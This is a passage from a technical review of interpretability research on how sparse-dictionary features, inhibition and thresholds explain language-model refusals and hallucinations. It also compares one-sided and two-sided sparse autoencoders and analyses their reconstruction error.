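| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he didn't write | Inhibit known-answer and known-entity features | Eventually a refusal |

The last two rows concern a mistake the model makes without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model named a famous deep learning paper by other people. It said it had no reliable information when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

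The known-answer features were inactive for Batson. For Karpathy, several known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they had negative edges into the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially inhibited the active features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised the name, which was enough to suppress the refusal even though the model lacked the answer. Once it had begun to answer, a famous paper from the right field was a plausible guess.

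On this account, the hallucination happened partly because a feature didn't fire. The active features explain why the model named a deep learning paper, but not why it named any paper at all.

### What the interventions establish

The changes in the model's answers are the best evidence, because they occurred in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, not only in the replacement model, and went in the predicted direction on several prompts. Changes in the activations of other features are weaker evidence. The researchers apply each intervention up to a chosen layer and hold all features before that layer at the values set by the intervention, so effects within that range agree with the graph's direct connections by construction.

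The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations to produce interesting effects, and Lindsey and colleagues infer from this that they had found only part of the mechanism. That the unknown-name features did not cause a refusal for Jordan supports the same conclusion.

Elsewhere in the paper, inhibiting a feature means clamping it to a negative multiple of its original activation. Suppose a known-answer feature contributes −2.5 to a "can't answer" feature. Setting the known-answer feature to zero removes that contribution, but setting it to minus its original value contributes +2.5, which could make the "can't answer" feature fire even if nothing else was driving it. A refusal after this kind of inhibition shows that the connection can have an effect, but not that the "can't answer" feature would have fired if the known-answer feature had merely been inactive.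 The Batkin prompt provides some of the missing evidence, since the "can't answer" features fire there without any intervention.

A cleaner test would inhibit the known-answer features while holding the "can't answer" features at zero. If the model still refused, the inhibition must have acted through something other than the "can't answer" features. One candidate is attention, which the attribution graphs hold fixed. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found sparse autoencoder directions for known and unknown entities. Steering along these directions made a chat model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. The steering also disrupted attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the final token. A model might therefore fail to answer because these heads don't carry the facts to the final token,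 as well as because refusal features are active.

Ameisen and colleagues also found that the replacement model predicted the effects of an intervention reasonably well one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between predicted and actual effects, but less accurately over subsequent layers. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The Jordan and Batkin comparison is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't show how many of the model's answers depend on it.

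### Refusal in other models

Some later work supports the causal role of familiarity. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) steered a model's state towards "familiar" for unknown and fabricated entities. The refusal rate fell from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, invented biographies. Steering the state away from "familiar" for known entities raised the refusal rate from 24% to 100%. The study used random directions of equal size as controls, which makes it less likely that steering in any direction would have the same effect if it were strong enough.

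However, detecting an unfamiliar entity doesn't necessarily lead to refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) identified a direction that perfectly separated fake entities from real ones, but this direction lowered the scores of refusal tokens and pushed the output towards fabrication. Asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model was about to repeat a fragment of the name.

The default also varies. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which gave 402 wrong answers and refused 147 times. All the refusals concerned events after the model's training cutoff. Using one of the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries, Kazei found a feature that promotes "As", the usual first word of a refusal ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."). The feature was active on every refusal and on 49% of the wrong answers. Adding its decoder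 direction to the model's state changed the most likely first word to a refusal opening on all 30 wrong answers tested, but only about a third became full refusals.

A search of all 32,768 features found no comparable feature for wrong answers. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and refuses only when something triggers it, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama 3.2 3B, which refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly, looks more like Haiku.

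If Kazei is right, models can make the same confident mistake for two different reasons. In Haiku, something suppressed the refusal features. In Qwen3-1.7B, the refusal feature is off on a wrong answer, perhaps because nothing is driving it. The evidence for this is indirect, because Kazei didn't trace the contributions to the feature, and the dictionary explained only half the variance in the states it described. But it is a good reason not to assume that suppression causes every missing refusal.

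### Inhibition in Othello and vision models

Board games make inhibition easier to interpret because the rules determine what counts as evidence. In Othello, a player may move to an empty square if the move traps a line of the opponent's pieces. A small transformer with three layers and 600,000 parameters predicts legal moves on a 6-by-6 board with 99.3% accuracy. A feature in its last layer represents A1, a corner square, being a legal move. Earlier features for suitable patterns of pieces have positive weights into this feature, while features that indicate A1 is occupied have negative weights and so count against the move.

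The same network has an inhibitory feature that tends to fire when A1 is legal but lowers the score for A1. It is inactive only when the model predicts the last move of the game. Similar features exist for other squares. One hypothesis is that they even out the scores in the middle of the game, when many moves are legal and no single one should dominate. If so, the feature's inactivity on the last move is useful because it avoids lowering the score of the one remaining legal move.

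This case is suggestive but less direct than the one in Haiku. The inhibitory feature has its effect while it is active, and there is no evidence that other features suppress it on the last move. The connections also come from the model's weights, without interventions to confirm them, and large weights can be interference.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives a clearer example of suppression in a one-layer model. It describes a feature that fires strongly on line breaks in computer code. The feature gets similar input from attention on other whitespace tokens, but those tokens have strong negative weights into it, so it mostly stays off. The suppression comes from the current token, not from another feature.

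Some negative edges are unimportant. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, and one of its features seems to mark 9 as an intermediate result. That feature's strongest negative effect is on the output "9", which could help keep the model from giving the intermediate result as its answer, but Lindsey and colleagues found the effect rather weak. The strongest negative inputs to "9" came from error terms, which can't be interpreted using the dictionary.

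Earlier research on vision models explains why standard tools tend to miss inhibition. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. The obvious counterpart is the images with the most negative pre-activations, but *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* points out that a ReLU discards how negative those values are, so −10 has the same effect on the network as −1. These images are also often uninformative. In an experiment, people could learn to predict a feature's most inhibiting images from its most exciting ones for features in the first layer of a network, but not for those in later layers.

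Negative weights are useful when they cancel something. A banana feature might respond to anything yellow and curved, including a duck's bill, unless other features count against it. Looking only at the most negative images would miss such cases, because the pre-activation may end up close to zero. The paper therefore looks for images with large contributions of both signs:

$$E^{+} = \sum_i \max(S_i, 0) \qquad\qquad E^{-} = \sum_i \max(-S_i, 0)$$

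where S is the estimated contribution of unit i in an earlier layer. Images that excite and inhibit a feature strongly at the same time are called maximally tense. Such an image can have nearly the same pre-activation as a blank one, and only the separate sums distinguish them.

Some of the tense images for a known curve detector contained one curve that excited it and another, elsewhere in the image, that inhibited it. A toy network trained on exclusive-or shows why cancellation can be necessary. Its output should respond when exactly one of two inputs is on. When both are on, a hidden "or" unit excites the output and a hidden "and" unit cancels that excitation.

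Because interference can produce the same pattern, the paper also selected the images with the most tension for each feature separately and measured how much these sets overlapped. In deeper layers of an image classifier, many features shared the same images, which suggests that much of the apparent tension was interference. A near-zero total made of large opposing parts may therefore reflect functional suppression, but doesn't establish it.

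### Why sub-threshold values need no effect of their own

The argument for suppression doesn't require sub-threshold values to influence later layers. What matters is the output that the feature would have written if it had fired. An invented example based on the Haiku circuit shows the difference. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1.0 and receives these contributions:

| Name in the question | Default input | Unknown name | Known answer | Pre-activation | Activation |
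|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | +2.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Jordan | +2.0 | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Karpathy | +2.0 | 0 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Suppose also that the feature promotes an apology with a virtual weight of 0.5. It contributes 1.5 to the apology for Batkin and nothing for Jordan or Karpathy. Without the known-answer contribution, the feature would fire at 2.0 for either of those two and contribute 1.0, so its inactivity explains why the apology receives 1.0 less than it otherwise would.

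This calculation does not use the pre-activations, −0.5 for Jordan and 0.8 for Karpathy. Jordan's is negative and Karpathy's is positive but below the threshold, yet the feature's effect on the apology is the same. Although a sub-threshold pre-activation has no effect itself, it can help to show how close the feature is to firing. For Karpathy, the feature would fire if the negative contribution shrank from 1.2 to just under 1.0, whereas for Jordan that contribution would have to shrink by more than half.

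Someone can therefore fully accept the case for thresholds, treat the 0.8 as useless to later layers, and still think the suppressed feature helps explain the answer. The two views conflict only if treating sub-threshold values as noise leads researchers to ignore inactive features.

### Which absent features count

One objection is that this view counts too many features as explanations. Almost all features are off when the model answers "Basketball", and many of them, such as one that promotes the word "tennis", would have changed the answer if they had fired strongly enough. If the tennis feature's inactivity explains the answer, so does the inactivity of all the others, and the explanation is no longer specific to Jordan.

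The reply is to count an inactive feature only if it fires on a closely matched input or would fire if a particular suppressor were removed. Ameisen and colleagues call such features "counterfactually active". They used the first criterion to compare prompts about known and unknown entities, and proposed the second as a way to search for features that are "one ablation away" from firing. The "can't answer" features meet the first criterion because they fire for Batkin, and the interventions give some evidence that they meet the second. The tennis feature presumably meets neither.

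The two criteria sometimes give different results. Features for basketball are active for Jordan and presumably inactive for Batkin, so they pass the matched-input test for explaining the model's answer about Batkin. Their inactivity helps to explain why the model doesn't output "Basketball", but they are probably undriven rather than suppressed. Comparing matched inputs can show which features changed, but finding out why requires examining the contributions to those features.

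The removal criterion can be too easy to meet if researchers can remove every negative contribution at once. For example, an irrelevant feature with a threshold of 1.0 might pick up interference from 200 active features, half contributing +0.02 each and half −0.02, giving it a pre-activation of zero. Removing all the negative contributions raises the pre-activation to 2.0, so the feature fires even though nothing specific was suppressing it. Removing any single contribution changes the total by only 0.02. The criterion is much more convincing when removing one feature, or one group with a clear shared meaning, makes a large difference.

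*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image diffusion models, gives an example of such specific suppression. It describes suppressor features whose negative edges inhibit a competing concept. To switch the image from one concept to the other, the researchers had to intervene on both the concept present and the features suppressing the alternative. If the alternative had been inactive only because nothing was driving it, removing its suppressors would have made no difference.

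What counts as an explanation also depends on what is being explained. The suppressed "can't answer" features are relevant to why Haiku answered the question about Jordan instead of refusing, but not to why it said "Basketball" rather than "Baseball", because they would have worked against both answers.

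## The view that one-sided dictionaries hide meaningful negative values

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries are one-sided, meaning that they set every negative pre-activation to zero, whether it is −0.1 or −20. Some researchers argue that this discards part of what the model represents. A strongly negative pre-activation might mean that the opposite of a concept is present, but the feature's activation would be zero, just as it would be on an input unrelated to the concept. On this view, the activation function causes this loss of information, and a different one could prevent it.

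### How a one-sided dictionary handles two poles

Suppose a direction d in the model's state represents gender, with positive values for male and negative values for female. If the state contains −3d, a feature that reads along d has a pre-activation of −3 and stays off. A one-sided dictionary can still represent this state if it has a second feature that reads along −d, whose pre-activation is +3. The dictionary then uses two features for one axis but loses nothing. If it lacks the second feature, −3d ends up in the error term.

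Sun and colleagues (2025) found that some features in dictionaries for Gemma 2 fire on 10% to 50% of tokens and form pairs with opposite decoder directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) discusses this finding and derives that a variable absent on more than half of inputs should get one feature, while a denser variable should get two opposite ones.

A simple case with an L1 penalty shows why. Suppose a quantity is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The decoder's bias can supply a middle value b, while one feature adds any excess above b and another subtracts any shortfall. Their combined activation is the distance from b, which is smallest on average when b is the median, 5. Each feature then fires on half of the inputs, which fits the observed ceiling of 50%. If the quantity is instead 0 on most inputs, the median is 0 and the second feature never fires.

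The two features in this example represent more and less of one quantity, not two opposite concepts, so a pair of opposite directions in a dictionary doesn't show that the model represents opposite concepts.

### Negative coefficients in steering vectors

An early argument against one-sided dictionaries came from steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's state to change its behaviour. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, asked why sparse autoencoders described these vectors so badly. They built each vector from pairs of prompts containing the same multiple-choice question, one ending in the answer that shows the behaviour and the other in the alternative. The steering vector is the average difference between the two states at the answer token:

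$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(x_n^{+} - x_n^{-}\right)$$

Their main example was corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They used a public JumpReLU dictionary with 16,384 features and an L0 of 173.

Encoding the steering vector directly gave almost the same result as encoding a vector of zeros. The most active feature, number 4888, had an activation of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zero vector. The second most active feature was also the same for both, with activations of 36.3 and 35.9. These two features were the most active for all seven behaviours the researchers tested. The steering vectors were much shorter than ordinary states, so the bias determined nearly all of the encoder's output.

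Making the vector longer doesn't solve this. On ordinary text, feature 4888's encoder direction gives a large negative reading whatever the prompt, and a bias of +86.2 brings the average pre-activation close to zero. Subtracting one state from another cancels the part they share, including the part that produced the negative reading. Scaling the difference can't restore it, so the bias has nothing to offset. (The example also shows that a reading can be strongly negative on almost every input and carry no information about any of them.)

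One-sidedness causes a separate problem when the encoder is applied to the difference between two prompts' states. If each state is a sum of features with positive activations, the difference generally has coefficients of both signs. A feature that is active at 1 on the positive prompt and 4 on the negative one should have a coefficient of −3, which a one-sided encoder can't produce.

To find such cases, Mayne and colleagues encoded the two prompts separately, subtracted their activations and averaged over all pairs. They then took the 100 features with the largest differences for each behaviour and counted the negative ones.

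| Behaviour | Negative among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 58 |
| Sycophancy | 56 |
| Hallucination | 55 |
| Preference for short-term reward | 51 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 50 |
| Refusal | 47 |
| Survival instinct | 44 |

The counts are estimates, since there is no true decomposition of the steering vectors to check them against. By these estimates, a description restricted to positive coefficients would miss about half of the largest changes. Every negative number in the table is the difference between two zero or positive activations from a one-sided dictionary, so a coefficient of −3 means that a feature was less active, not that its opposite was present. The counts therefore don't show that the dictionary lost anything when it encoded an ordinary state.

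A negative coefficient on one feature can also appear as a misleading positive coefficient on another. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones. Feature 3517 rarely fired on either set, but its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of 14004. Moving away from 14004 therefore means moving towards 3517, so the steering vector had a strong positive projection on 3517.

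The better description can depend on the state to which the vector is added. Suppose both features have reading directions of length 1 and no bias, and the steering vector subtracts 2 along the direction of 14004. If 14004 is active at 3 and nothing else is present, it falls to 1, while 3517's reading rises from −2.46 to −0.82 and stays below zero, so 3517 remains off. If neither feature is present, 14004's reading falls to −2 and it stays off, but 3517's reading rises to 1.64 and it can fire. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the vector alone isn't enough to determine which description is right. They suggest encoding the two prompts first and subtracting afterwards, which keeps the encoder's inputs normal and allows negative coefficients without changing the dictionary.

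### AbsTopK

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, changed the dictionary instead. Their activation function keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, and sets the rest to zero. In the invented example from the beginning, the pre-activations are 2.4, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 and −1.5. With k = 2, TopK keeps 2.4 and 0.9, while AbsTopK keeps 2.4 and −1.5.

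The rule comes from sparse coding, an older method that searches for a few coefficients whose weighted directions add up to the input. A standard algorithm alternates between a step that reduces the reconstruction error and a step that makes the coefficients sparse. Zhu and colleagues show that one round of this algorithm, starting from zero and with learned weights, has the form of an SAE encoder. If u is the vector of pre-activations, the sparsifying step solves

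$$\min_{z}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|z-u\|^2 \quad\text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries in } z$$

Keeping an entry unchanged adds nothing to the objective, and dropping it adds half its square, so the best choice is to keep the k entries largest in absolute value. This operation is called hard thresholding. Requiring z to be non-negative as well turns the solution into TopK. A negative entry then adds half its square whether or not it is one of the k kept, because the closest permitted value is zero.

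The derivation shows that AbsTopK follows from dropping the non-negativity constraint, but not that the constraint is wrong. If a model adds a direction when a concept is present and does nothing when the concept is absent, true coefficients are never negative, and the constraint helps exclude errors.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of allowing negative values with pairs of sentences that differ only in the word "man" or "woman". One feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". A one-sided dictionary would need two features to capture both sides of this contrast, or would miss one side.

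AbsTopK reconstructed the states more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU in most settings across four language models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen3-4B. On six kinds of benchmark task at eight combinations of model and layer, it had the best score in 40 of 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. These wins included all 16 comparisons on two tests that remove selected features and measure the effect on a classifier. In the test that removes a misleading cue such as gender from a classifier of professions, AbsTopK scored 0.35 at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.26 for TopK and 0.28 for JumpReLU.

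The gains in steering were smaller. At the same layer, steering with an AbsTopK feature raised the model's score on HarmBench, a test of how safely it handles harmful requests, from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK and 79.1 for JumpReLU. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to about 75 with the others. A vector built from labelled examples, in the same way as the steering vectors above, scored slightly higher than AbsTopK on HarmBench in three of four settings.

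AbsTopK has an advantage in these comparisons because, with the same number of features, it can write in twice as many directions as a one-sided dictionary. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra capacity and would appear even if no feature had two related poles.

### Two thresholds instead of one

The derivation above also gives a version with thresholds instead of a fixed k, which Zhu and colleagues left for later work. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, call theirs BiJumpReLU:

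$$\sigma(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z < \tau^{-} \text{ or } z > \tau^{+} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each feature has two learned thresholds, one negative and one positive. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* had introduced a similar function with an almost identical name in May 2026.

Hu and colleagues argue that a dictionary should allow both positive and negative values because a direction and its reverse are geometrically equivalent, which leaves no reason to favor one. They are equivalent in the space, but the model may not use them equally. The paper's formal definition of a representational unit allows only non-negative coefficients, although its theorem about finding such units allows both signs.

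The theorem's thresholds depend on interference. Suppose any two directions overlap by at most 0.02 and ten concepts are present, each with a strength of at most 2 in either direction. An absent concept's reading is then at most 10 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.4 from zero. The other nine concepts can weaken a present concept's reading by at most 0.36. If every present concept has a strength of more than 0.76, thresholds of −0.4 and +0.4 perfectly separate present concepts from absent ones.

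A two-sided dictionary still treats small values as noise. It sets both −0.2 and +0.2 to zero because they are small, so a faint concept is as likely to be lost on the negative side as on the positive side. AbsTopK likewise sets every value to zero except the k largest in magnitude.

The guarantee also applies only when few concepts are present. With 80 concepts instead of ten, the same formula requires a minimum strength of about 6.4, which is impossible if the maximum is 2. Interference is usually far below this worst case, because contributions of opposite sign cancel. The theorem's claim of exact reconstruction also holds only if the active concepts don't interfere with one another. If two concepts overlap by 0.02 and both have a strength of 2, each is measured as 2.04, and a threshold doesn't correct the error.

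In experiments on language and image-generation models, BiJumpReLU had the best scores in all eight combinations of model and dataset. On Wikipedia text in the smaller Gemma 2 model, it explained 97.3% of the variation in the states, compared with 94.9% for JumpReLU, 88.7% for TopK and 88.1% for AbsTopK. It also came first on stability, with 99.8 compared with 98.4 for JumpReLU and about 39 for the two TopK variants. The stability score is high when few features are active at once and their directions overlap little.

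The large gap in stability is weak evidence about the effect of allowing negative values. Hu and colleagues fixed k at 50 for the TopK variants and used one penalty for the others, so the dictionaries differed in how many features were active. Reducing k from 50 to 20 raised TopK's stability in this setting from 39 to 85 and lowered the variation explained from 89% to 80%. The TopK variants were also poorly trained by current standards, with about 16% of their features in use. JumpReLU is a better comparison for BiJumpReLU, which explained 2.3 percentage points more of the variation, again without matched sparsity.

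The dictionaries may also have had too little training data. Each dictionary for a language model had more than 210,000 features but was trained on only 300,000 states. With so few examples per feature, a dictionary could reconstruct well partly by memorising individual states, and one whose features can be positive or negative has more capacity to do this.

### Conflicting reconstruction results

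Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, expected AbsTopK to improve reconstruction, but it made reconstruction worse. On Pythia-160M, its error was 0.177, compared with 0.166 for TopK. On the vision model DINOv2, the error was 0.235 for AbsTopK and 0.217 for TopK. AbsTopK also did worse on all four benchmark measures for Pythia-160M, including the two feature-removal tests on which it had consistently done better before. On the removal of misleading cues, it scored 0.33, compared with 0.38 for TopK.

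Nelson and colleagues suggest that this test may favour TopK, because the test sets features to zero, and zero clearly means absence only in a one-sided dictionary. Such a bias can't explain the conflict, because Zhu and colleagues also removed features in their version of the test and AbsTopK still did better.

The results on artificial data are more informative. Nelson and colleagues built states from 4,096 known directions whose strengths were positive and negative equally often. On these states, AbsTopK cut the error from 0.447 to 0.318 and recovered much more consistent directions, so a two-sided dictionary does help when the data are two-sided. The advantage disappeared on real states, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that most of what these models represent is not symmetrical in this way.

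The studies also differ in almost every choice that could affect the comparison.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Nelson and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Pythia-70M, GPT-2, Gemma 2, Qwen3-4B | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2, Qwen3.5-9B, Olmo-Hybrid-7B |
| Features per dimension of the state | 16 | 5 | 54 to 96 |
| k | 51 to 256 | 40 | 50 |
| Training states per dictionary | about 123 million | 512 million | 300,000 |
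| AbsTopK's reconstruction compared with TopK's | Mostly better | Worse | About equal |

Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the disagreement. One possible difference is how the two groups handled dead features. Nelson's group trained every dictionary with an auxiliary loss that revives them, while Hu and colleagues trained the TopK variants on reconstruction error alone. Without a way to revive dead features, AbsTopK might have an advantage unrelated to opposite concepts, because a feature that can be selected with either sign has two chances to stay in use.

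The figures from Hu and colleagues fit this explanation. AbsTopK reconstructed better than TopK in four of their eight cases, the same four in which the share of features it used was 3 to 11 percentage points higher. In the other four, the shares differed by about one point or less and TopK reconstructed slightly better. With eight cases and wide margins of error, this is only suggestive. Training both kinds of dictionary with and without the auxiliary loss, at the same width and k, would test the explanation directly.

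*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* adds a comparison of its own two-sided dictionary with a one-sided Gated one, at equal width and an L0 of 64. The two-sided dictionary explained 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points more variation in MLP outputs, 0.6 to 0.8 points less in attention outputs, and about the same in the residual stream. It also had far fewer dead features in the MLP outputs. Taken together, these results do not show that two-sided dictionaries generally reconstruct better or worse than one-sided ones.

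### Three meanings of "negative"

Better reconstruction with a two-sided dictionary wouldn't show that negative activations mean anything in particular. Researchers use "negative" for an opposite concept, a reading caused by overlap between feature directions, and inhibition by another feature. A two-sided dictionary handles these three cases differently.

AbsTopK was designed for opposite concepts. In this case, the state contains −3d because the model represents the opposite of what +3d represents, as with "woman" and "man". A two-sided dictionary can recover this with one feature if the absolute value is large enough to pass the threshold or rank among the top k.

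Features whose two sides have opposite meanings seem to be uncommon. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, between 4% and 77% of features had usable activations on both sides, depending on the model and site. But judges who didn't know which method a feature came from could rarely name an opposition between its two sides. For example, one feature had the phrase "Parent Revolution" on one side and media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other. The judges also rarely found an opposition between nearly opposite pairs of features in one-sided dictionaries.

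One explanation is superposition, in which a network can store two unrelated concepts in opposite directions, as the small networks described earlier did. A one-sided dictionary gives each concept its own feature, while a two-sided dictionary can merge them into one. Merging is efficient but makes the feature harder to interpret, because its positive and negative values represent unrelated concepts.

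The same study found that changing one signed feature could push the model's behaviour in either direction, while changing a pair of supposedly opposite one-sided features did not. This is useful for steering, but it shows only that the model responds to both directions, not that it normally uses both or that they have opposite meanings.

Overlap produces negative readings even when the negative side represents no concept, as with feature C's −1.2 in the earlier two-dimensional example. A two-sided dictionary with thresholds at −1 and +1 would activate feature C and add a spurious component to the reconstruction. Because it allows negative activations, its thresholds have to exclude interference on both sides, which means twice as many spurious readings as in a one-sided dictionary. This may partly explain why AbsTopK did worse on some real models.

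The sign of a pre-activation is a poor guide to whether a feature was inhibited, because inhibition concerns how the pre-activation came about. The suppressed transcoder features in the earlier examples had pre-activations of +0.2 and −1.5. Both kinds of dictionary set the +0.2 to zero. At −1.5, a one-sided transcoder leaves the feature off, while a two-sided one might activate it and write the reverse of its usual output. A "can't answer" feature would then lower the score of an apology instead of just not raising it. If the original model only stops promoting the apology, the two-sided transcoder has added an effect that the model doesn't have. In both examples, the activation doesn't show that another feature did the inhibiting.

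## What part of a sub-threshold value reaches later layers

The original model doesn't apply the dictionary's threshold, so a sub-threshold value may still affect later layers. How to measure that effect depends on whether researchers use the dictionary to observe the model or to replace part of it.

### Observing a model and replacing part of it

Researchers normally run a sparse autoencoder on a copy of a model's state x to see which features are active, while the later layers still receive x itself. Setting a feature to zero in the autoencoder therefore removes nothing from the model. To test a feature's effect, researchers have to edit x, usually by subtracting the feature's activation times its decoder direction. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses this kind of edit, which leaves the error term in place. An inactive feature has an activation of zero,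 so the edit subtracts nothing and the output stays the same, even if later layers use the feature's sub-threshold value.

Other experiments replace the state with the reconstruction. The later layers then lose the whole error term, including any sub-threshold values it contains.

In a replacement model, an inactive transcoder feature writes nothing, so any response the real MLP had to the faint value becomes part of the error term. The faint component itself stays in the residual stream, where later attention heads and transcoders can still read it. Ameisen and colleagues add the error terms back so that the replacement model matches the original on a given prompt. The MLP's response then still affects later layers, but the attribution graph assigns it to an error node instead of a feature.

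Here, the causal influence of a sub-threshold value means the change in the original model's output from removing only the corresponding part of the state.

### A faint value that a later neuron uses

Suppose a dictionary has two features whose decoder directions, d₁ and d₂, have length 1 and are at right angles. Each encoder reads along its feature's decoder direction, with no bias and a threshold of 0.5. The state is

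$$x = 0.4\,d_1 + 5\,d_2$$

Feature 1 has a pre-activation of 0.4 and stays off, while feature 2 is active at 5. The reconstruction is 5·d₂ and the error is 0.4·d₁.

Now suppose a neuron in a later layer multiplies the component along d₁ by 3, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU:

| State the neuron reads | Component along d₁ | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original state | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
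| Reconstruction only | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The error makes up only 0.6% of the state's squared length, yet it determines whether this neuron fires. If the neuron subtracted 1.5 instead of 1, its output would be zero in both rows, so the faint value would have no effect on it. The thresholds of the model's neurons can differ from the dictionary's threshold, which partly reflects the penalty that training applies to each active feature.

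A pre-activation of 0.4 can occur with no reconstruction error. Suppose instead that d₁ and d₂ overlap by 0.08 and the state is just 5·d₂. Feature 1 again has a pre-activation of 0.08 × 5 = 0.4, but the reconstruction is exact. The later neuron still outputs 0.2, this time because of concept 2, and replacing the state with its reconstruction would change nothing.

The two cases differ in the corrected reading introduced earlier, d₁ · (x − x̂), which is 0.4 in the first and 0 in the second. A dictionary can therefore discard all, part or none of a sub-threshold value, and one has to look at the error term to find out how much.

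### What the error term contains and does

The most detailed study of the error term is by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They examined public dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 states from ordinary text. For each dictionary they fitted the linear map that best predicts the error from the state, which splits the error in two:

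$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The reasoning is that when a concept missing from the dictionary is present, it adds to the error in proportion to its strength, so a linear map can capture that part of the error. Errors that the dictionary itself introduces, for example by activating the wrong features, need not follow this pattern.

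The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary, and for less in dictionaries with more features or a higher L0. Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each part of the error from one dictionary. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. Both differences are in the expected direction but small, so the nonlinear part may still contain recognisable concepts.

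Replacing the state at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with its reconstruction made next-token predictions worse. Adding back one part of the error at a time recovered a share of the lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size, with the linear part perhaps recovering slightly more than expected. The nonlinear part therefore also affects the model's predictions, even if it contains fewer missing concepts.

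In GPT-2, replacing a state with its reconstruction changed the predictions much more than a random change of the same size, which had suggested that the error was unusually important. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, traced most of this gap to the kind of random change used. Real states vary much more in some directions than in others, and a uniformly random change mostly misses the directions that matter. When they used the difference between two realistic states as the random direction, its effect was generally close to that of the dictionary's error, although the match varied considerably between layers.

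The error therefore seems to matter about as much as any realistic change of its size. The same study also found that, for standard autoencoders, errors from sparser dictionaries changed the output more, even when the error vectors were equally long. This fits the idea that a tight limit on active features pushes useful values into the error, but the sparser dictionaries had also learned different directions, which could explain the result too.

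### How much of the error comes from thresholds

For dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 near 60, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of variation left unexplained as the number of features W grows:

$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

The second term shrinks towards zero in larger dictionaries, and they attribute it to absent features, meaning concepts the dictionary hasn't learned yet. The constant is the error that would remain at any size. The nonlinear error stayed near 0.122 at every size, which leaves 0.064 for linear error that more features wouldn't remove. Evaluating the curve at three sizes gives these shares of the variation in the states:

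| Features | Absent features | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| 131,072 | 6.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 25.1% |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |

By this estimate, missing concepts cause about 40% of the error in the smallest dictionary and 15% in the largest. Thresholded values can appear in any of the three columns, so the rest of the error can't simply be attributed to thresholds.

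Sub-threshold features can look like absent features. In the example above, a larger dictionary might learn a single feature that points along 0.4·d₁ + 5·d₂. That feature would reconstruct the state perfectly, removing the error of 0.4·d₁. On the curve, this would look like learning an absent feature, although the smaller dictionary already had a feature for d₁ that was inactive.

Sub-threshold values can also look like linear error. If a concept is always too faint to activate its feature, the error contains all of it, in proportion to its strength, so a linear map can't distinguish it from a concept that has no feature.

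If the concept sometimes exceeds the threshold, most of the error is nonlinear. Suppose a rare concept has a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1 when it is present, and its feature has a threshold of 0.5. The error rises with the strength up to 0.5 and then drops to zero. The best linear prediction from the strength explains only an eighth of the variation in this error.

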